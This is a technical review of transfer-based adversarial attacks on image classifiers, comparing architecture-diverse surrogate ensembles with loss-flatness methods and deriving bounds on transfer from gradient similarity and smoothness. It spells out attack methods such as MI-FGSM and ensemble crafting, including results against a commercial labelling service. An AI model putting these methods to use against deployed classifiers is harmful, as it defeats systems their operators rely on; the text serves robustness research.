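# Which surrogate ensembles transfer best: architecture diversity versus loss flatness

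## Attacking an unseen classifier through several known ones

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "pug" or "viaduct". An adversarial example is a picture whose pixels have been changed, in ways a person would hardly notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Making one is easy with a copy of the classifier, because the attacker can compute how the output responds to each pixel. An outsider usually has no copy, but adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture built to fool one network often fools another that the attacker has no access to. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share that transfers at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending among other things on the two models and the data.

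An attacker can improve the odds by crafting the image against several known models at once. These models are called surrogates, or members, and together they form the ensemble. The unseen model is the target. Here the attacker cannot send trial images to the target and see its outputs, so success depends on which surrogates the attacker collects and how the attack uses them.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker beforehand, which is much harder on an unseen model. In both cases, a perturbation budget ε caps the change to each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each one to change by up to four levels.

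The usual measure of an untargeted attack is its attack success rate, the percentage of adversarial examples that a given target misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, count every wrong answer, whatever caused it. Across 27 attacks, the error rate of one adversarially trained target (a model trained on adversarial examples to resist them) ranged only from 39.7% to 49.7%, while that of an ordinary vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) ranged from 7.5% to 68.4%. The attacks probably did not cause most of the roughly 40% minimum error, since adversarially trained models also make more mistakes on untouched images. On such a target, the differences between attacks are more informative than the success rates themselves.

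### The ensemble loss and one step of the attack

The attack needs a number that is low when a model is fooled. For an untargeted attack a convenient choice is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 this attack loss is about −0.1; at 0.01 it is about −4.6. Averaging over the members gives the ensemble loss, here in the form that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, use:

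$$L_{\text{ens}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f_i(x),y),\qquad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $x$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ the members. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. (Many attacks average the members' raw output scores, the logits, and compute a single loss from the average.)

The standard way to lower this loss is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. Each step starts by running the current image through every member and computing the ensemble loss. Working backwards through the networks then yields the gradient, which lists for every pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The attack keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. Finally it clips any pixel that has left the budget, or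 the valid range of pixel values, back to the nearest permitted value:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(x_t-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_{\text{ens}}(x_t))\big)$$

With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, the step size α is typically 1.6/255, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the last one.

I-FGSM fools the models it runs on almost without fail and transfers badly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a remedy that has since become the default starting point for other attacks. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

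$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla L_{\text{ens}}(x_t)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{ens}}(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(x_t-\alpha\,\text{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

Raw gradients vary widely in size from step to step, so the division scales them all to the same overall size. The decay factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count at each step. At μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM, and Dong and colleagues found that attacks transferred best around μ = 1. If the rescaled gradient at one pixel is 4, −1 and 2 over three steps, in some small unit, I-FGSM moves the pixel down, up and down. With μ = 1 the running totals are 4, 3 and 5, so MI-FGSM moves it down all three times.

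MI-FGSM transferred much better than I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues used both methods to build untargeted examples on a single network, Inception v3, at a budget of 16/255. Both methods fooled Inception v3 every time, but against ResNet-152, I-FGSM succeeded on 16.2% of images and MI-FGSM on 35.6%. The researchers attributed the difference to MI-FGSM's steadier direction, which they measured. They also allowed for a simpler explanation, that steadier steps move the image further from the original within the same budget, which may help on its own.

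### The first ensemble attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had introduced the ensemble attack a year earlier in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, averaging the members' predicted probabilities. They used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Each model in turn was the target, with the other four as surrogates. Ensembles helped most with targeted attacks, which try to make the target predict a chosen wrong label. That label carried over to another model at most 4% of the time with a single surrogate, but with four it carried over in 11% of cases when GoogLeNet was the target and in 46% when ResNet-50 was.

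The targeted comparison is slightly confounded because the ensemble images were also more distorted, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 pixel levels against 23. But when Liu and colleagues tried more distortion in the single-surrogate attacks, it did not make them succeed. In the untargeted case, the ensemble did better with less distortion. At least 94% of its images fooled the held-out model at a distortion of about 17, compared with 61% to 95% for single surrogates at about 23. All these distortions exceed what a cap of 16/255 permits, so the percentages are not comparable with later ones.

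Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the picture for 76% of the images built on four surrogates, and labels close to the target label for 18%. For images built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged the labels by eye.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models, taken at the same image, were almost at right angles to each other, so the direction that most increases one classifier's loss is almost no guide to the direction that most increases another's. Adversarial examples still transferred, so transfer seems to depend on more than the gradient at the starting image. For one photograph of an anemone fish, they mapped where each of five models stopped recognising the fish along two directions in pixel space, and the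 models' boundaries lay close together.

Dong and colleagues then combined ensembles with momentum. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, examples built on one of three networks fooled Inception v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time, and averaging the losses of all three raised this to 81.9%. Using more networks also helps against recent targets. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone fooled Swin, a vision transformer, on 28.1% of images. A plain ensemble attack on four convolutional networks (the older type, which slides small filters across the image) fooled it on 65.3%.

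### Failure to transfer as overfitting

Dong and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial example to training a classifier, an analogy that most later theory has adopted. Training adjusts a classifier's weights so that it does well on a fixed set of images, in the hope that it will also do well on new ones. An attack similarly adjusts the pixels of one image to fool a fixed set of models, in the hope that the image will also fool new ones. The adversarial example therefore corresponds to the trained weights and the surrogates to the training data, and an image that fools the surrogates but not the target has overfitted.

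Their experiments support this. A one-step attack on Inception v3 fooled that model only 72.3% of the time, compared with 100% for ten steps of I-FGSM, but it transferred to ResNet-152 more often, at 25.3% compared with 16.2%. As they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, success on the unseen models gradually fell because the attack increasingly exploited peculiarities of the model it was run on.

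Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into definitions. They treat the surrogates as draws from a probability distribution over possible models. What the attacker would like to optimise is the expected loss over that whole distribution,

$$L_{\text{pop}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\,[L(f(x),y)],$$

and what the attacker can compute is $L_{\text{ens}}$, an average over a handful of draws. Learning theory calls these the population risk and the empirical risk. An attack transfers well on average when lowering the second also lowers the first.

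The analogy between surrogate classifiers and training images is imperfect. A classifier may train on a million images, but an ensemble seldom has more than a handful of members, and Chen and colleagues point out that guarantees that rely on a large sample are worth little at that size. The members are also not independent draws, because they often share training data and much of their design, and there is no agreed population of classifiers to draw from. A target of a type missing from the ensemble is more like an image from a different camera than a new test image. Choosing surrogates is therefore a sampling problem that the analogy does not readily solve.

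### Smoothness, flatness and a matter of sign

Two properties recur in the theory under similar names. Smoothness belongs to a model. It describes how slowly the model's loss gradient changes as the input changes, and a common way to state it is the smallest β for which

$$\|\nabla L(x)-\nabla L(x')\|\le\beta\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs; the smaller β is, the smoother the model. Flatness belongs to one adversarial example. It describes how little the attack loss rises when somebody nudges that example, and Chen and colleagues work with the worst case,

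$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\,L_{\text{ens}}(x+\delta)-L_{\text{ens}}(x),$$

where $r$ is the size of the nudge. A small value means a flat spot and a large one a sharp spot. Neither property guarantees the other. A loss that rises like a straight ramp is perfectly smooth, since its gradient never changes, and it is flat nowhere if the ramp is steep. A rugged loss can still contain one broad, level basin.

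A network's weights can also be flat, meaning that its training loss rises little when they change slightly. Researchers have long linked this kind of flatness to good performance on new data, and some of the attacks that search for flat regions in pixel space are modelled on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for flat weights. The link between flat weights and generalisation is at most weak evidence about flatness in pixel space. The dispute over surrogate ensembles concerns smooth models and flat adversarial examples.

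The papers also use opposite sign conventions for the loss. Yao and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues before them, maximise the classifier's ordinary loss, so their best adversarial examples lie at maxima. Chen and colleagues minimise the negative of that loss, which turns the maxima into minima without changing their flatness. A lower value of the attack loss defined above is always better for the attacker, so a "flat maximum" in a paper that maximises the ordinary loss is a flat minimum here.

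### The usual test, and why budgets matter

Most experiments use the same 1,000 images, which come from a contest that Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers gathered photographs that no public dataset had used, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released these 1,000 for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the perturbation budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

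Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM on eight models and averaged 78.2% across the defences, but scored only 13.6% against the most resistant one.

A typical set-up today, used by Wang and colleagues, attacks the 1,000 development images in ten steps with a budget of 16/255, using MI-FGSM as the base method that others extend. Some papers report results at 4/255, and success rates at the two budgets are not comparable. Chen and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on the same six surrogates at both budgets, and it succeeded against the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 20.5% of images at 4/255 and 59.2% at 16/255.

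No conversion factor can make results at different budgets comparable, because the ranking of methods can change as well. Against the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, Chen and colleagues' common weakness attack beat plain MI-FGSM by 95.4% to 81.6% at the larger budget but lost by 35.8% to 40.4% at the smaller one. A claim that one ensemble transfers better than another therefore needs to include the budget.

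### Three answers

Researchers have proposed three main ways to make an ensemble work, and an attacker could in principle use all three at once. The first is to mix architecture families, combining convolutional networks with vision transformers, so that the attack cannot depend on a weakness found in only one family. The second is to pick smooth models whose gradients differ, on the reasoning that an image that fools them all depends little on any single one. The third is to steer the image to a point where the ensemble loss is low and flat, so that it still fools a target whose loss surface is shifted slightly from that of the ensemble members.

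## Mixing convolutional networks and vision transformers

The case for mixing convolutional networks and vision transformers rests on how differently they process images. Each small filter in a convolutional network responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, anywhere in the image. Later layers combine neighbouring responses, so each response can depend on a larger area of the image than in the layer before. A vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position and passes the lists through self-attention layers. In these layers, each patch's new list is a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on the image. Opposite corners can therefore affect each other from the first layer.

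Because of these designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers may have different weaknesses. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that self-attention tends to smooth out fine texture while convolution tends to emphasise it, so fine-grained noise that misleads a convolutional network could have little effect on a transformer. The two families also rely on different parts of an image. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,000 images in which the regions that mattered most to ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, were replaced with random noise. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for other convolutional networks but by less than 10% for vision transformers.

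*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) cites a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, a self-attention layer with the right weights can perform a convolution. The architectures alone therefore don't guarantee that trained transformers and convolutional networks have different weaknesses, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

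### Measurements from 2021

Mahmood and colleagues ran that experiment soon after vision transformers appeared, using one surrogate at a time. They compared vision transformers with two kinds of convolutional network, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). Like the vision transformers, the BiT models had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the usual ImageNet. For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three attacks on one model and recorded the highest success rate against the other. The perturbation budget on ImageNet was about 16/255.

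The averages below cover every pair of different ImageNet models, from three vision transformers, two BiT models and two ResNets.

| Image crafted on | Success on vision transformers | Success on BiT models | Success on ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 59% | 33% | 37% |
| BiT model | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| ResNet | 24% | 40% | 88% |

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples generally transfer well within a group of models and poorly between groups, though they noted exceptions. The BiT models are a large one. Images crafted on one BiT model fooled the other only 26% of the time, less often than images crafted on ResNets did. BiT surrogates also did worse than ResNets against vision transformers, even though the BiT models and the transformers shared pre-training data.

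These figures are dated, since the models are five years old and attacks have improved a great deal. But the researchers also found a practical problem with mixed ensembles that is still relevant. When they attacked a vision transformer and a BiT model together on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, and weighted the two gradients equally, the attack fooled the BiT model on 99.9% of images and the transformer on 5.1%. They had to give the transformer's gradient 99.98% of the weight before the attack fooled both about three quarters of the time. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, equal weights favoured the transformer instead. This was not a test of transfer, because both models were in the ensemble. But a transformer that barely affects the crafted image can do little to improve that image's transfer to other transformers.

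### Changing the mix

Zou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many members of each family to include. They designed an attack called NAMEA for mixed ensembles. At each step, NAMEA goes through the members in random order and computes two gradients for each, one from the current image and one from the same image with the region that member relies on most covered by random noise. It then adds the two gradients, on the idea that the areas one family neglects are often those the other family uses. Leaving out the second gradient lowered the success rate by 9.2 percentage points on average.

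In an appendix, the researchers varied the ensemble's members. Their base method was I-FGSM, the plain iterative attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the targets were nine vision transformers and eight convolutional networks. In the table, DeiT-T, ViT-T and Swin-T are small vision transformers, and the other named members are convolutional.

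| Surrogates | Convolutional : transformer | NAMEA's success on transformers | NAMEA's success on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, DeiT-T | 1:1 | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, DeiT-T | 2:1 | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, DeiT-T, ViT-T | 1:2 | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, BiT-101, DeiT-T | 3:1 | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, DeiT-T, ViT-T | 2:2 | 46.7% | 51.0% |
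| ResNet-18, DeiT-T, ViT-T, Swin-T | 1:3 | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| Convolutional networks only | | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Transformers only | | 41.1% | 26.6% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that, as long as an ensemble includes at least one model from each family, a larger share of transformers raises success on transformers and has little effect on convolutional targets. When the ratio of convolutional networks to transformers changed from 3:1 to 1:3, success rose by 17.8 points on transformers and fell by 5.7 on convolutional networks. SMER, an earlier ensemble attack, gained 16.7 points on transformers and lost 1.7 on convolutional networks. The common weakness attack of Chen and colleagues was an exception, with 28.8% success on transformers at 3:1 and 28.6% at 1:3.

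Part of the pattern arises because some targets are close relatives of the surrogates. The 1:3 ensemble is the only mixed one that contains Swin-T, and the larger Swin-B is one of the nine transformer targets. NAMEA's success rate on Swin-B rose from 21.8% with the 2:2 ensemble to 56.1% with the 1:3 ensemble, while its average over the other eight transformers rose only from 49.8% to about 51.6%. The gain from 2:2 to 1:3 therefore mostly reflects the benefit of including a smaller version of a target in the ensemble, rather than the larger share of transformers.

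The three-member ensembles offer a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the third member is Inception v3 or ViT-T. Replacing the convolutional network with the transformer raised attack success on transformers by 9.5 points and lowered it on convolutional networks by 1.5 points. This supports the researchers' conclusion, though the evidence comes from a single swap.

Success on convolutional targets may have held steady because all of these ensembles included ResNet-18, and half of the eight convolutional targets are ResNets or close variants. Adding ResNet-18 to Inception v3 and DeiT-T raised success on convolutional targets from 22.0% to 43.3%. One well-chosen convolutional surrogate may be enough for most of these targets, so the rest of the ensemble could be transformers. It is unclear whether this would work against a more varied set of convolutional networks.

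### Ensembles made only of transformers

Zou and colleagues also reported "no stark difference" between transformer and convolutional targets when every surrogate was a transformer. But in their results, NAMEA fooled transformers 41.1% of the time and convolutional networks 26.6%, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap was about twice as wide for the all-convolutional ensemble, which fooled convolutional networks 41.8% of the time and transformers 13.4%.

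In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger set of attacks on an all-transformer ensemble. They used four vision transformers as surrogates, 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. With I-FGSM, a baseline that simply averaged the ensemble members fooled four normally trained transformers 58.6% of the time on average, and four normally trained convolutional networks 36.1% of the time. With the same surrogates and targets, adding momentum (MI-FGSM) raised these figures to 73.6% and 63.6%, which narrowed the gap between the families from 22.5 points to 10.

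Weak attacks may therefore account for a large part of the apparent barrier between model families. After ten steps, the plain ensemble attack still fooled two of its own four surrogate models less than 80% of the time. Tripling the step size alone raised average success on the convolutional and hybrid targets from 48.1% to 65.5% across four base attacks.

Their full method also makes the surrogates more varied without leaving the transformer family. It creates several versions of each transformer by randomly switching off parts of its self-attention, rescaling the attention weights or mixing features between positions, and it tunes the amount of randomness on separate images. With momentum, the method reached 99.1% on the four transformers and 94.6% on the four convolutional networks. An attacker can thus do very well against convolutional networks without using one as a surrogate, at least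 at 16/255 and against the older Inception and ResNet designs that Cao and colleagues used. Success rates this close to 100% also make a gap harder to detect. The comparison used the same four transformers as surrogates throughout, so it doesn't show whether replacing one of them with a convolutional network would have worked better.

### Why transfer is uneven

In several of these experiments, images crafted on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. In the 2021 ImageNet results, the success rate was 37% from vision transformers to ResNets and 24% from ResNets to vision transformers. For NAMEA's single-family ensembles, the corresponding rates were 26.6% and 13.4%. Zou and colleagues think transformers have this advantage because they capture global information, which yields perturbations that work on more kinds of model. They did not test this explanation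 separately.

Another possible cause is that some targets are easier to fool. A success rate reflects both how general the surrogate's perturbations are and how fragile the target is. In the 2021 study, for example, images crafted on vision transformers, the other BiT model and ResNets all fooled the largest BiT model between 24% and 27% of the time, so the choice of surrogate made almost no difference. Mahmood and colleagues also plotted how each model's prediction changed as they added increasing noise to a single image. The ResNets misclassified the image after small changes, while the transformers tolerated random noise much better. If that holds for most images, ResNets will look like easy targets whichever family the surrogate comes from.

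The direction of the asymmetry can also reverse between datasets. Excluding a hybrid model, images crafted on vision transformers fooled ResNets about 16% of the time on CIFAR-10, while images crafted on ResNets fooled vision transformers about 7% of the time. On CIFAR-100 the rates were 11% and 20%, so ResNets were the better surrogates. The architectures and the budget were the same on both datasets, which suggests that transformers don't have a fixed advantage.

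Transfer also varies within an architecture family. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between different vision transformers. Between convolutional networks, the rates ranged from 72% to 82.4%, depending on which model was the surrogate and which was the target. In that setting, a single transformer would be a better surrogate for other transformers than a single convolutional network would be for other convolutional networks.

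### Family, or what comes with it

Models from different families usually differ in much else, including training data, image resolution and the way the first layer reads the pixels. Hwang and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers and excluded any that had used extra training data, learned from another model's outputs or worked at an unusual resolution. They also kept only models with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that a gap in quality would not distort the comparison. For each pair they crafted images on both models at a budget of 8/255 and computed a similarity score, which can be written as

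$$\text{SAT}(A,B)=\log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{p_{A\to B}+p_{B\to A}}{2}\right\}\right]$$

Here $p_{A\to B}$ is the percentage of images crafted on $A$ that fool $B$, counting only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. The score averages the two directions, so it does not reflect asymmetry. A pair with rates of 50% and 10% gets the same score as a pair with 30% both ways.

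The researchers then described each model by 13 design features and trained a regression model to predict the similarity scores from the differences in those features. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values at random and checking how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. Input resolution and the design of the stem (the first layer or layers) mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or normalisation. Because Hwang and colleagues had limited the differences in data and accuracy, this is the best evidence that network type has an effect of its own. It is not conclusive, because design features often occur together. Many transformers share a patch-based stem, for instance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stem from that of the network type.

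When Hwang and colleagues grouped the 69 models by similarity, several groups included models from more than one family. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows from transformer design, shared a group with the transformer Swin-T, and both have a stem that processes the image in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Two networks with neither convolutional blocks nor standard self-attention shared a group with ordinary vision transformers that use the same 16-by-16 patches. ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, was in a group of mostly convolutional networks. An attacker who picks surrogates by family name alone could therefore choose near-duplicates and overlook useful variety within a family.

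The 2021 measurements also suggest that a difference in resolution reduces transfer. At 224 pixels, images crafted on ViT-L-16 fooled ViT-B-16, which has half as many layers, 90.9% of the time. Images crafted on a version of ViT-L-16 that takes 512-pixel inputs fooled ViT-B-16 only 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4%). The difference in depth evidently did little to reduce transfer, while the difference in resolution cancelled the benefit of sharing a family. Resizing may have damaged the perturbations, in which case the two models could still have similar weaknesses that the attack failed to exploit.

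Patch size made a smaller difference. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 differ mainly in patch width, which is 32 pixels in the first and 16 in the second. On CIFAR-10, images crafted on ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-B-16 84.1% of the time, and those crafted on ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-B-32 57.1% of the time.

Pre-training data cannot explain the whole pattern, since vision transformers and BiT models had both learned from ImageNet-21K and still transferred poorly to each other. It can still matter a great deal for a single surrogate. In another test, Mahmood and colleagues let an attacker label 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images by querying the target, a ViT-L-16, and train a surrogate on the answers. Images from a ViT-B-32 surrogate pre-trained on ImageNet-21K fooled the target 47% of the time. Without pre-training, the shared transformer architecture was of little use, and the ViT-B-32 success rate was 7.6%, compared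 with 15.6% for VGG-16, a convolutional network. Transformers trained from scratch on so few images are probably poor classifiers, so this test does not separate the effect of the pre-training data from the quality of the surrogate.

The surrogate's training method also affects transfer between families. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging images than ordinary ones, whether the attack transferred from convolutional networks to transformers or the reverse. If a comparison of families does not match training methods, an effect of training can therefore look like an effect of architecture.

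Models can also share weaknesses because they learned from a common source. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure shared weaknesses by counting how many altered versions of one image an attacker needs to together fool a given share of a pool of models, then dividing that count by the size of the pool. For example, if two altered versions together fool 17 of 20 models, the score at 85% coverage is at most 2/20, or 0.1. A low score means the models share many weaknesses.

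The study tested the idea on three pools of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers. The first pool used one simple architecture and varied only the random starting weights. The second also varied the training data and settings, and the third added a range of convolutional networks. Fooling the third pool took substantially more distinct attacks than fooling either of the others. This fits the case for mixing architectures, but the convolutional networks may also have been harder to fool individually, which would raise the number of attacks needed even if their weaknesses overlapped.

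In a second experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the architectures fixed and trained all 20 models in the most varied pool further on 240,000 digit images labeled by a single ResNet-18. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate against individual models changed little. The models' weaknesses had become more alike despite their different architectures. Either the new images or the shared teacher's labels could be responsible, since all the models received both. The pool contained no vision transformers, so it is unknown how much a common teacher would reduce the differences between them and convolutional networks.

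## Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

A model's family is only a rough guide to transfer, so some theorists have studied properties of the loss instead. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved a lower and an upper bound on how often adversarial examples transfer between two models. Both bounds depend on the models' smoothness and on their gradient similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients at the same image.

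Gradient similarity cannot explain transfer by itself, since Liu and colleagues' examples transferred between models whose gradients were almost at right angles. Yang and colleagues point out that the decision boundaries of two classifiers (the surfaces where the predicted label changes) can be arbitrarily close together yet at right angles almost everywhere, but only if they are very jagged. An image that crosses one of these boundaries soon crosses the other, even though the models' gradients are dissimilar. On a surface this rough, the gradient at the starting image describes the loss only very near that image.

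### Assumptions and symbols

Let F be the surrogate and G the target. The proofs use each classifier's ordinary loss ℓ, which an untargeted attack is designed to increase. This loss has the opposite sign from the attack loss, but that does not affect gradient similarity.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\delta,\ \epsilon_2$ | The perturbation, and the cap on its Euclidean length |
| $a$ | The largest share of images on which the attack fails to fool the surrogate |
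| $\eta_F,\ \eta_G$ | The two models' error rates on clean images |
| $\xi_F,\ \xi_G$ | The two models' average losses on clean images |
| $S_{\min},\ S_{\max}$ | The lowest and highest gradient similarity at any input, for any label |
| $\beta$ | A smoothness constant that holds for both models |
| $B$ | The greatest length that either model's gradient reaches |
| $\ell_{\min}$ | The lowest loss that either model gives a wrong label on a clean image |

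The cap here applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes), not to each pixel. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a per-pixel cap of 4/255 on a 224-by-224 colour image allows a length of up to about 6, and a cap of 16/255 allows up to about 24.

### The lower bound

Yang and colleagues count a transfer when both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the altered one. Transfer fails if either model mislabels the clean image, the attack fails on the surrogate, or the target still labels the altered image correctly. Their proof subtracts the probabilities of these events from 1. Only the last probability is unknown, so the rest of the proof bounds it.

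A Taylor expansion estimates the target's loss at the altered image as its clean loss plus $\delta\cdot\nabla\ell_G$, the change that the gradient predicts. Because a smooth model's gradient changes slowly, the error of this estimate has a limit:

$$\big|\ell_G(x+\delta,y)-\ell_G(x,y)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell_G(x,y)\big|\le\tfrac12\beta\epsilon_2^2$$

The target changes its answer once its loss for the correct label exceeds its loss for some wrong label. Dividing by the gradient's length turns this condition into a distance. Let $u_G$ be the target's gradient rescaled to length 1, so that $\delta\cdot u_G$ is how far the perturbation moves the image in that direction. The perturbation is then certain to fool the target if it moves at least

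$$d_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\tfrac12\beta\epsilon_2^2}{\|\nabla\ell_G(x,y)\|}$$

where $y'$ runs over the wrong labels and the maximum is over clean images. The numerator is the rise in loss that the attack needs, plus the largest possible Taylor error.

The same reasoning for the surrogate gives a distance $d_F$ that the perturbation must cover before it can fool the surrogate on any image:

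$$d_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y')-\ell_F(x,y)-\tfrac12\beta\epsilon_2^2}{\|\nabla\ell_F(x,y)\|}$$

The attack fools the surrogate on at least a fraction $1-a$ of images, so it must have moved each of those images at least $d_F$ along the surrogate's gradient.

Gradient similarity connects the two models. The tips of two arrows of length 1 with cosine $S$ are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart, so a perturbation of length $\epsilon_2$ can lose at most $\epsilon_2\sqrt{2-2S}$ of its progress when measured along the target's gradient instead of the surrogate's. On the images that fool the surrogate, therefore,

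$$\delta\cdot u_G\ \ge\ d_F-\epsilon_2\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$$

This gives a minimum for the average progress along the target's gradient. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, then limits how often that progress falls short of $d_G$. Putting the pieces together gives the lower bound for untargeted attacks:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-a)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\epsilon_2(1+a)-d_F(1-a)}{\epsilon_2-d_G}-\frac{\epsilon_2(1-a)}{\epsilon_2-d_G}\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$$

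The bound for targeted attacks has the same form, except that the attack must lower the loss for the chosen label.

Yang and colleagues summarise the bound as $C-k\sqrt{1-S_{\min}}$, with $C$ and $k$ both positive, so that more similar gradients guarantee more transfer. But nothing in the theorem ensures that $C$ is positive. For a perfect attack on perfectly accurate models ($a=\eta_F=\eta_G=0$), the bound simplifies to

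$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ \frac{(d_F-d_G)-\epsilon_2\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}}{\epsilon_2-d_G}$$

The bound is uninformative even when the target is an exact copy of the surrogate. Transfer is then certain and the square root is zero, but $d_F$ cannot exceed $d_G$, because $d_F$ is the minimum of a quantity over images, minus the Taylor error, and $d_G$ is the maximum of the same quantity, plus that error. The guaranteed transfer rate is therefore zero or less. The bound is also uninformative whenever $S_{\min}$ is 0.5 or lower and $d_G$ is not negative, because the square root is then at least 1 and $d_F$ cannot exceed $\epsilon_2$. Measured similarities between different architectures are far below 0.5.

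The bound guarantees something only if $d_F$ exceeds $d_G$, meaning the surrogate must be harder to fool on its easiest image than the target is on its hardest. Experiments show a much milder version of this asymmetry. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found, for both image classifiers and vision-language models, that perturbations transferred better from robust systems to non-robust ones than the other way round. The paper's explanation is that robust models respond to compact, meaningful regions of an image, while non-robust ones also respond to scattered regions that do not affect a robust target. Non-robust targets are also easier to fool with almost any perturbation, which would produce the same asymmetry.

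### The upper bound, and what smoothness adds

The upper bound relies on the fact that no single direction can align closely with two diverging gradients. The best compromise is the direction halfway between them, so at least one model's gradient has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}$ with the perturbation. This limit is 1 for identical gradients and about 0.71 for gradients at right angles.

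For at least one of the two models, then, the loss for the correct label rises by at most $\epsilon_2B\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}$, plus a Taylor error. Meanwhile the loss for a wrong label can fall by at most $\epsilon_2B$, plus another Taylor error. If these changes together are too small to close the gap between the labels, the attack can succeed only on images where the model's clean loss was already high. Accurate models have few such images, and Markov's inequality limits how many:

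$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \le\ \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon_2B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon_2^2}$$

The bound holds only while the denominator is positive, which means for small perturbations.

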